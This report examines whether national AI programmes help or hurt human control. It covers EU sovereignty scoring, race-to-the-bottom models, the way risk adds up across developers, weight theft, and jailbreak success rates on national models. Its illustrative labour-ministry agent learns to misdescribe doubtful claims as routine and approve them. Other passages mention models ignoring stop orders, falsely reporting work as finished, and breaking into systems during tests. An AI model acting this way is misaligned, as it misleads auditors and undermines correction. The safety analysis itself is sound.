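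- *SEAL-3*: EU actors have meaningful influence, and outsiders have only marginal control.
- *SEAL-4*: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

According to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, a bidder's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. This level matters more than the score, which the Commission used only to compare bidders that had reached the minimum, SEAL-2. The Commission admits that SEAL-4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

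None of the listed criteria measures whether a model resists correction. If two companies made identical bids, except that one company's model sometimes ignored instructions to stop, both would get the same score and level. The objective for data and AI comes closest to covering this, because it includes whether customers can audit the use of AI models. The security objective also gives credit for access to logs and for independent audits. These could help someone discover the fault, but the company earns its points for having the logs, regardless of what they show. Assessors also rely on bidders' answers, supporting documents and public information, so they would learn about the fault only if somebody had already found and reported it.

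It would be unfair to criticise the framework for this, since the Commission designed it to compare cloud providers and has other rules for AI safety. But a high score does not prove that people can control the AI that runs on the service.

One of the European Commission's criteria could even work against human control. Under the strategic objective, the Commission gives credit for the ability to keep a service running "against requests to cease or suspend" it. A European ministry would understandably want this after June 2026. But a foreign developer might also ask its customers to suspend a model after finding a dangerous flaw in it, and the criterion makes no exception for such requests. A provider that can carry on is not obliged to, and a sensible one would stop. In the later guidance, the Commission drops the phrase about requests and refers only to the loss of vendor support. At SEAL-2,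 it accepts a service that keeps running after a break with its supplier but no longer receives updates or security patches, so the customer loses one way of correcting the service.

These scores may soon matter more. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the act would require member states to assess sovereignty risks before they buy cloud services for critical public work. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels, from infrastructure located in the EU to full control of the supply chain. The intermediate levels cover ownership, staff and independence from other countries. All four levels concern national control.

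If governments buy AI according to such levels, companies will have a strong reason to raise their sovereignty level but no similar reason to make their models easier to correct. Orlowski warns of a similar imbalance in public spending, with too much going to prestigious national projects and too little to less visible work such as testing systems for failures.

### A ministry with its own model

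Suppose a labour ministry uses an AI agent to process unemployment claims. The agent checks each application against employers' records, then approves the payment or refers the claim to a caseworker. A domestic company trained the model, and the ministry runs its own copy on servers on site. Citizens maintain the system under domestic law, and no foreign government can switch it off. Its chips are imported, but the system would otherwise score very well on sovereignty.

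Human control requires that people can direct the agent, oversee it, correct it and stop it. The ministry has the right to give the agent any instructions it likes, but it can't rely on the agent to follow them. Suppose the ministry tells the agent to clear a backlog and refer every doubtful claim to a caseworker. During training, however, the developers rewarded the agent for completed claims, and a referral did not count as complete. The agent has therefore learned to describe some doubtful claims as routine and approve them.

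The ministry keeps complete records that no supplier can withhold, which makes oversight look easier than it is. Its auditors have thousands of claims to review, so they read the agent's summaries, in which the doubtful claims look routine. They could check the agent better by giving caseworkers a random sample of the original applications and comparing the caseworkers' decisions with the agent's. This takes staff and time, and the ministry would need to do the same with a foreign model.

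The domestic model's clearest advantage is in correction. The ministry can have the agent retrained without asking a foreign company, and can insist that the developer send its engineers. Retraining may solve the problem, or it may teach the agent to refer only those doubtful claims that resemble the new training examples while it continues to approve other doubtful ones. The government can order the developer to fix this, but the developer may not know how.

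The ministry can stop the agent by turning off the servers, and nobody abroad can prevent it. But a shutdown will not recover payments already sent. If the agent has passed tasks to AI agents in other ministries, those agents may carry on without it. And if the caseworkers who used to process claims have left, a shutdown would leave people without money for rent, so the minister may decide to keep a faulty agent running. To be able to stop the agent in practice, the ministry would have to keep enough caseworkers to do the work by hand, decide in advance who can order a shutdown, and rehearse one.

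## Does a national AI programme make a race to build advanced AI more dangerous?

A national AI programme makes a race more dangerous if it gets close enough to the leading developers that they cut back on safety to stay ahead. In late 2026, most programmes are too far behind for that. They could still add to the danger indirectly, by worsening relations between the leading developers or by helping a developer close to the lead.

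### How a race trades safety for speed

Testing an AI system and fixing what the tests reveal takes time and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this trade-off into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Three quantities describe each team:

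- *Capability* is how good the team is at building AI before it takes any precautions.
- *Safety level* (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- *Enmity* (e) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

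A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − d. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − d, and since a disaster is worth 0, that is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the second team. Cutting corners therefore pays when

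s − d > (1 − e) × s, or, after rearranging, s > d/e.

The leader cannot choose a safety level above d/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A lower level would only add to the leader's own risk, because it would win anyway. It therefore chooses d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. The probability of disaster is one minus that safety level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a shorter argument.

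It helps to think of the gap as time. If complete precautions would delay a team by ten months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.3 and a one-month lead is a gap of 0.1. The formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 1** | 70% | 90% |
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 40% | 80% |

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, the second team has 0.7, and a government starts its own programme. If the programme enters at 0.9, the leader's gap over its closest rival shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and with full enmity the risk rises from 70% to 90%. If it enters at 0.5, the risk stays at 70%, because the programme would have to give up even more safety than the second team to win, so the leader can ignore it. A programme that entered at 1.5 would make the race safer, because it would lead by 0.5 and could take more precautions, but no middle power is likely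 to reach that level.

These percentages depend on the assumptions that precautions reduce speed at a fixed rate and that a single winner takes everything, so they are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on enmity, which compares the harm from losing the race with the harm from a disaster. If a government thought a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing, its enmity would be 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete precautions. The race is most dangerous when governments consider losing catastrophic or don't take the risk of a disaster seriously.

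### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Governments and companies often keep their progress secret, so Armstrong and colleagues also modelled races with hidden capabilities. In one version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the biggest risks because they expect to lose otherwise. In another, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

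For two teams, the formulas give the following average risks. A safety level can never set a team back by more than 1, so the wider the range of possible capabilities, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
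| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that can't tell whether an extra risk would help has little reason to take it. Knowing a rival's capability as well as one's own makes the race safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak. When they know both, the risk is high whenever the teams are close in capability.

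*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. Without luck, the model gives the same d/e as Armstrong and colleagues found. More luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. With luck included, knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In one worked example, it becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

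Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. Most countries without nuclear weapons did not race to build them. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability, but everyone knew how far behind they were, and they chose not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right. The non-nuclear countries also had another reason not to race, because a treaty offered them civilian technology in return for not building weapons.

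If the model is right, a national AI programme is least worrying when it is far behind and everybody knows it. The programme then gives the leaders no reason to hurry, and the country has little to gain from taking risks to catch up.

### When catching up reduces the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, concludes that narrowing the gap between rivals can make a race either more or less dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait until it understands the dangers better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy early unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only a little behind does deploy early, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

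Most middle powers with AI programmes are on fairly good terms with at least one of the leaders. They are moderately hostile at worst, so for them both this model and the simpler one imply that staying behind is safer than catching up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines whether states need to race at all. It considers the argument that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. This argument rests on the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful could also defeat its owner if people lost control of it. To give one country such a lead, AI would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Competition would also draw money and staff away from research on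 control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where the United States might race because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China would build one if it did not. This could happen even if it regarded Chinese superintelligence and loss of control as equally bad. A serious new programme in another country could also lead the leading states to race, by giving them one more reason to doubt that everyone will hold back.

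A programme that is slightly behind could do the most harm when other states agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. But if the laggard fears it less, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing to overtake it. The model includes only two states because much of the world's computing power and talent is concentrated in a few places. If a third country had a programme close to the frontier, a pause agreed between the United States and China would give it a chance to overtake them.

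*AI Sovereignty: A Qualitative Model of Strategic Competition* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) is the work that deals most directly with sovereignty. In its diagram of causes and effects, a country's AI power grows with its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. A government that starts to measure itself against a rival may build up its own supplies and try to damage the rival's, and the rival may do the same. Some of this is already happening. On 1 March 2026, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The model is preliminary, and Clancy and Naugle have yet to turn it into a simulation. It also leaves out safety, so it can explain how an arms race might start but not whether people would lose control of the AI.

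Clancy and Naugle distinguish a country's AI power, measured by the total computing capacity it can use, from its sovereignty, measured by the share of that capacity that is its own. A country that replaces rented foreign computing with the same amount at home becomes more sovereign without becoming more powerful, and gives its rivals little reason to speed up.

### How far behind are national programmes?

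Any country can get fairly close to the frontier by downloading an open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

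These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can prepare a model for a public test. A country also does not learn how to build new models by downloading an existing one.

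Models from outside the United States and China are further behind. In October 2026 the best of them was Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It scored 38 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Open-weight models from four Chinese companies scored higher.

South Korea has one of the most ambitious national programmes. It plans to spend 530 billion won by 2027 on models that Korean companies train from scratch, according to 吳 (2026), *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*. In 2025, according to the same article, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and about $1 billion in South Korea.

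The programme had aims other than getting close to the frontier. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis tested the four remaining Korean models. The start-up Motif came first with 47 points, and the others scored between 31 and 37. But these results counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the government's assessment, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026). The opinions of experts and users counted for 60. Five days later the government dropped Motif and kept the other three, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026).

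The Korean government has also said that its public AI service, due on 15 December, performs 90% as well as paid foreign services. But in independent tests, the companies' own models trail the best foreign ones by up to 58 points out of 100, according to 东方财富网's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026). The government's claim is unlikely to alarm Washington or Beijing because anyone can look up the scores. Khrushchev's boast was dangerous partly because Americans couldn't easily check it.

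South Korea may not settle for second-tier models. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government plans a separate programme from March 2027 that aims at the frontier, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won. That is almost nine times the budget of the existing project, but only about 1% of what private investors spent on AI in the United States in 2025. The programme could produce a much better Korean model that is still far behind the leading models.

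None of these programmes currently determines how much time the leading developer has for safety. The leading American company's closest competitor is probably another American company, and the nearest foreign challengers are Chinese. Even China may not be trying as hard as Americans assume. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American rush to be first could start a race to the bottom on safety, but they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

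### The case against strong sovereignty

Frazier (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that national programmes can contribute to an arms race even when they are far from winning it. Frazier is criticising strong AI sovereignty, the fully domestic kind described in section 1.

Frazier argues that when governments come to see AI as a matter of national security, they channel development through approved institutions. Because advanced AI is so expensive, the money goes to large state-backed projects with ties to the military. Research once shared across borders becomes secret, countries cooperate less, and each ends up facing the hostile rivals it had feared. Medicine, climate science and other civilian uses lose out.

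In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would increase enmity without changing the gap. Enmity can matter just as much. With a gap of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%, even though no new team has joined. But the risk depends on enmity between the leading teams, and a Korean or French model is unlikely to change how the American and Chinese governments see each other.

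Much of the influence seems to run from the leaders to everyone else. Frazier describes how the United States limited other countries' access to advanced chips and then turned towards an "America only" approach, which Frazier expects others to copy. The export order of June 2026, issued after Frazier's article, fits this account well. By the following month, fears about access to foreign models had sped up South Korea's plans for its own cybersecurity model, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). If the United States wants fewer national programmes, it could start by making access to its chips and models more dependable.

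The usual reply to Frazier is that staying out of the race doesn't slow the leaders down. A model by RAND, an American research institute, supports this. RAND compared the benefits governments expect from being first with the risks they see, and its results suggest that governments' incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Armstrong and colleagues' formula also supports the reply, because removing a team in third place or lower doesn't change the gap between the top two.

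This is a good defence of a modest programme but not of an ambitious one. If South Korea's frontier project did reach second place, it would narrow the gap and leave the leader less able to take precautions. A government therefore can't consistently promise voters a programme that will compete with the best in the world and tell critics that it makes no difference to the race.

Even a modest programme can affect competition between the leading developers if it helps one of them. Suppose a national laboratory publishes a cheaper way of training models, and the second-placed company adopts it before the leader does. The gap between the two companies shrinks, even though the laboratory's own model is a year behind. If a discovery makes safety precautions cheaper, however, the leader can take more of them without losing its place. Stafford and colleagues warn that a safer technology can also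 tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

Frazier proposes two ways to reduce the pressure. Governments could put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, for example 5%, into independent funds for civilian AI. They could also agree to share AI technology by default, so that a country would have to justify withholding it. Countries that accepted more transparency would get access to more advanced technology. The funds are easier to set up, since each country can create its own, but they would do little about the fear of being cut off. Access agreements deal with that fear directly, but they would require the United States to give up some of the power it used in June. Its refusal to promise Europe continued access suggests that it isn't ready to do so.

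## Do more independent developers mean more chances of losing control?

Every additional developer adds a chance of losing control, even if it is as careful as the others. The added chance may be very small if the developer's models are weak, or if they would fail for the same reasons as everyone else's. Developers can also make each other safer by finding one another's mistakes and by keeping any one group from gaining too much power.

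### How the chances add up

Suppose a developer has a probability p of losing control of an AI system over some period, such as ten years. It gets through the period safely with a probability of 1 − p. If the developers' failures have nothing to do with each other, n developers all get through safely with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them loses control is therefore

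1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 2% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9% with three developers and about 18.3% with ten. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk per developer.

A weak national programme has a lower p than a leading developer that takes the same care, because its AI is less able to evade control. Many programmes are likely to stay weak. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

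If three leading developers each have a 2% risk of losing control, the total risk is 5.9%. Adding five national programmes with a risk of 0.1% each would raise the total to about 6.4%. A fourth leading developer would add four times as much risk as the five programmes combined. The three leaders could offset the risk added by the programmes if each cut its risk from 2% to 1.84%. But if the five programmes caught up and their risk also rose to 2% each, the total would be 14.9%.

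The formula holds each developer's risk fixed, so it leaves out the competitive pressure described in section 4, through which a newcomer can raise the other developers' risk. It also counts every loss of control equally. If most were small incidents that people contained within a day, ten developers would have more of them than three, but the world could cope. The total matters most if a single failure could harm everyone.

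### When failures have a common cause

Developers' failures are sometimes related. In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm told all four developers about the breaches in late July and described them as one issue. Anthropic says that the instructions for its models' test described a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The formula would treat the four developers as four separate chances of failure, although their failures had a common cause.

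Shared training methods or a shared base model could have the same effect. Suppose half of each developer's 2% risk comes from a flaw that all of them share, and half from its own mistakes. The chance that at least one of ten developers loses control is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^10, or 10.5%.

| Chance that at least one loses control | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| **All causes separate** | 5.9% | 18.3% |
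| **Half of the risk shared** | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| **All of the risk shared** | 2% | 2% |

A shared cause of failure makes it less likely that at least one developer loses control, but much more likely that all of them do. If the causes are separate, the chance that all three developers lose control in the same period is 1 in 125,000. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, the chance is about 1 in 100. If all three did, there might be no sound AI system left to replace the faulty ones.

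National programmes could easily share a cause of failure. Stanford FSI's memo discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers would use open-source models and varied hardware to avoid depending on the United States or China. If they all adapted the same base model, their systems could have the same flaws even if the countries were politically independent of each other. Researchers call this the "component sharing hypothesis" (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

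Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. Likely causes include overlapping training data and similar training methods and architecture.

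These results depend on how much agreement one would expect from unrelated models, which *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines. Unrelated models can give the same wrong answer because a question is misleading. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answer to each question. Across 38 models, they still found more shared errors than chance would explain. The excess was about half as large for the pairs of models whose writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs.

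All of these studies measured wrong answers or poor forecasts. Models that make the same mistakes in an exam may not try to evade control in the same circumstances, so the studies don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### The most optimistic developer decides

People can also lose control of AI through a deliberate decision, such as publishing a dangerous model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the actor with the most favourable opinion of the step decides for all of them. That opinion is likely to be too favourable.

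In their model, each actor estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the chance that someone takes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance that one actor wrongly thinks it beneficial. Suppose the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, at least one of four does so about 50% of the time, and at least one of ten does so 82% of the time. This happens even though every actor wants the best for everyone and their estimates are right on average.

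Suppose ten countries each have a model that could copy itself to other computers if someone removed its safeguards. Nine governments keep the weights private. The tenth believes that the benefits to its universities and hospitals outweigh the danger, and publishes its model's weights. The other nine made the right decision, but it protects nobody once those weights are public. Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country with the most favorable view of publishing is the most likely to allow it.

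Real governments may be more inclined to publish than the model assumes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes strategic reasons for releasing weights, and Stanford FSI's memo notes that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks that countries share. A government that has hardly considered these risks is likely to underestimate them.

Deploying a model without publishing it is usually less dangerous to others. A country that lets an AI agent manage its hospitals mainly endangers its own patients, and it may be able to withdraw the agent later. The curse still applies if the agent can act on the internet, because other countries then bear some of the risk without agreeing to it.

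When many actors could take the same step, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they share their evidence, vote, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. Before releasing a model, a government could similarly ask why other countries with similar models have kept them private.

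The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such caution. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, but they suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures. One failure they cite is Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A dangerous model with public weights would be hard to take back, as the rabbits were, whereas scientists can drop a bad theory.

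The curse also works in reverse, because any one country can block a plan that needs everyone's consent. A pause needs two signatures if only two countries have frontier AI, but ten if ten have it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that AI development in more countries would make restraint harder to negotiate for this reason.

### How capability spreads

The number of organisations with a powerful model can grow through theft, even if no government starts a new programme. According to Barnett, the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

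When several laboratories have equally good models, a thief needs to break into only one of them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds up the rates at which someone could obtain a model by different routes. If thieves would succeed against any one laboratory once every ten years on average, the first theft from a group of four would come after two and a half years on average. A state-run laboratory might be a harder target, because governments have secret intelligence about attackers that private companies lack.

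Capability also spreads when staff change jobs. A national programme may hire a few experienced researchers from abroad, who then train local colleagues. Some of those colleagues may later take what they learned to a company or country with weaker rules. Barnett thinks few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a handful of moves could matter.

Open-weight release spreads a model fastest. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A release can therefore create thousands of new operators, any of whom could remove the safeguards or connect the model to dangerous tools. Websites can delete the copies they host, but not the copies people have downloaded. The developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it.

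Even a developer that never publishes a model may be unable to prove that the model has been destroyed. Training normally produces many copies of the weights on different chips, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If a country built a model that everyone came to regard as too dangerous, its rivals would have to take its word that no copy remained.

Keeping weights private has drawbacks too. In Commey's model, it gives skilled attackers an advantage if they can find a substitute sooner than defenders can, perhaps by stealing a model or using a foreign one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions alone push AI use into places that are harder to govern and leave poorer countries more dependent. These are good arguments about misuse, since defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. They are less convincing about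 loss of control, because every extra operator is another person who could run the model carelessly. However, outside researchers can study a public model closely and may discover a dangerous tendency that its developer missed.

### One project or several?

If more developers mean more risk, governments could merge them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The paper mostly uses "Western" to mean American. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

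The formula gives a rough limit on how risky a single merged project could be before it was worse than separate companies. If three companies each have a separate risk of 2%, their combined risk is 5.9%, so the limit is almost three times the risk of each company. If the companies already share half of their risk, the limit falls to 3.9%, so merging similar companies has less benefit.

Forethought expects a single project to lose some of the checks that rivals provide. Competing developers have the expertise to recognise misconduct in each other's work and a commercial reason to expose it. They may also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research. Without competent outsiders, a few people could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves and perhaps use it to seize power. The government could impose rules against this, but Forethought doubts they would hold once the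 project became very powerful.

Having several developers also makes it easier to stop using a faulty model. If a hospital can switch to another company's model within a day, its managers have less reason to keep using one that has started to ignore instructions.

These advantages depend on developers being different enough to notice each other's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among programs written by five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Human researchers at a rival company may notice more, particularly if they use different methods.

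Security could favour either a single project or several. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks the American government could protect several projects well enough, but lists this as something it may be wrong about. Its conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control altogether. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher should worry more about the number of chances to lose control and less about which people would hold power, because those people might soon lose it to AI.

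The debate has since widened to include projects that several governments would run together, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. Such a project could give middle powers a share in frontier AI without a separate programme in each country. But it reduces the risk only if it replaces developers that would otherwise be at the frontier. If the five weak programmes in the earlier example merged into one with a 2% risk, the number of developers would fall from eight to four, but the total risk would rise from 6.4% to 7.8%.

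Some of the disagreement is about facts that governments could investigate. They could hire experts to attack several laboratories in authorised exercises, to find out whether more than one can be secure. They could also ask anyone who proposes a single project to show how its limits would stay in place under a leader who wanted to remove them. Forethought has seen no convincing plan for this. China's reaction to a merger would be harder to test in advance.

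The most useful evidence would be a shared record of accidents and near misses at all the leading developers. It could show how often the same flaw appears at several developers, and whether rivals find problems that a developer has overlooked. If rivals often find such problems, that would strengthen the case for several developers, but if failures are separate and rivals rarely catch them, the case for fewer would be stronger. Companies currently share too little to build such a record. In August 2026, Irregular declined to tell a journalist whether the same problem had affected any of its other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public the following month.

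## Is a state's own AI better overseen than foreign AI?

A state can oversee its own AI more closely than foreign AI, but it doesn't always do so. Ownership gives it access to evidence that a foreign company could withhold. However, researchers have found weak safeguards in several national models. A government that relies on an AI system for its security or prestige also has reasons to stop others from examining that system.

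### What ownership offers

The records of a model's training can reveal misalignment before anyone uses the model. In section 3's example, a labour ministry's AI agent approved doubtful claims because its developers had rewarded completed claims but not referrals. An auditor with the training records could have noticed the flaw in the rewards before the ministry used the agent, while one with only the finished agent would have had to catch it approving claims it should have referred.

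Testers with access to a model's weights can run it as often as they like without telling the developer what they are looking for. They can remove its safeguards to see what it is capable of, and study its internal calculations for signs that it is concealing something. This access can also help them check for misalignment, although researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights. A government can test a foreign model in the same ways if the weights are public.

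Logs record what a system did after deployment. A customer that rents a model can keep its own requests and the answers, but only the supplier can compare them with other customers' records. A state that runs the model itself could compare logs from a tax office and a port and notice the same odd behaviour in both. Logs can expose misalignment too, if they cover the right actions and somebody reads them.

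Domestic courts mostly help prevent carelessness, because a judge can order a developer to hand over records or compensate someone its AI has harmed. The freedom to modify or withdraw a system limits the damage from misalignment once someone has found it, but doesn't help anyone detect the misalignment.

A state has all of these advantages only if it trained the model itself. A domestic company may keep its records secret until a law or a court forces it to share them. A country that adapts a foreign open-weight model has the weights but usually not the original training records. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim et al., 2025) notes that the training data of most sovereign models remains secret.

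### How strong are national models' safeguards?

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University tested how easily users could get national models to break their own rules. They wrote ten harmful requests, such as asking how to make convincing fake identity documents, and combined each with 75 texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, for a total of 750 attempts per model.

| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded |
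|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta, United States | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, United States | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden, Sweden | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 73.6% |

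The Thai and Swedish results are the most informative, because both developers started from Llama3-8B and trained it further on their own languages. Attacks worked more than twice as often on the Thai version as on the original, and four and a half times as often on the Swedish one. The Swedish model also gave harmful answers to five of the ten requests when the researchers asked plainly, while Llama3-8B gave none. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and later training can weaken those refusals even if nobody intends it to. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either adaptation.

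The further training did not clearly improve the models' knowledge of their countries either. On multiple-choice questions about Norway, the Swedish model got 61% right and Llama3-8B got 62%. On questions about Thailand, the Thai model got 46% and Llama3-8B got 47%. Native speakers did find the Thai model's answers much more fluent, which benefits Thai users.

Many national systems are adapted from foreign models and inherit their faults. Suppose a foreign developer accidentally trained a model to report unfinished work as finished. A ministry that adapts the model inherits this fault without the records that would explain where it came from. The ministry may therefore know less about the adapted model than the foreign developer does, even if it owns the model outright.

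The Korean study used only one method of attack, on models from around 2024, and LG has since built newer models for South Korea's national programme. Chae and colleagues mention Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, as an example of sovereign AI but did not test it. They also did not test K2 Think, another Emirati model, which came out only in September 2025.

Results from other tests are more mixed. *IndicJR*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, tested models with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. When prompts required an answer in a fixed format, attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time against both Meta's Llama and a model from Sarvam, an Indian company with government backing. With free-form prompts, nearly all attacks succeeded against every model. The Indian model was therefore no safer in Indian languages than the foreign models, though they were hardly safer either.

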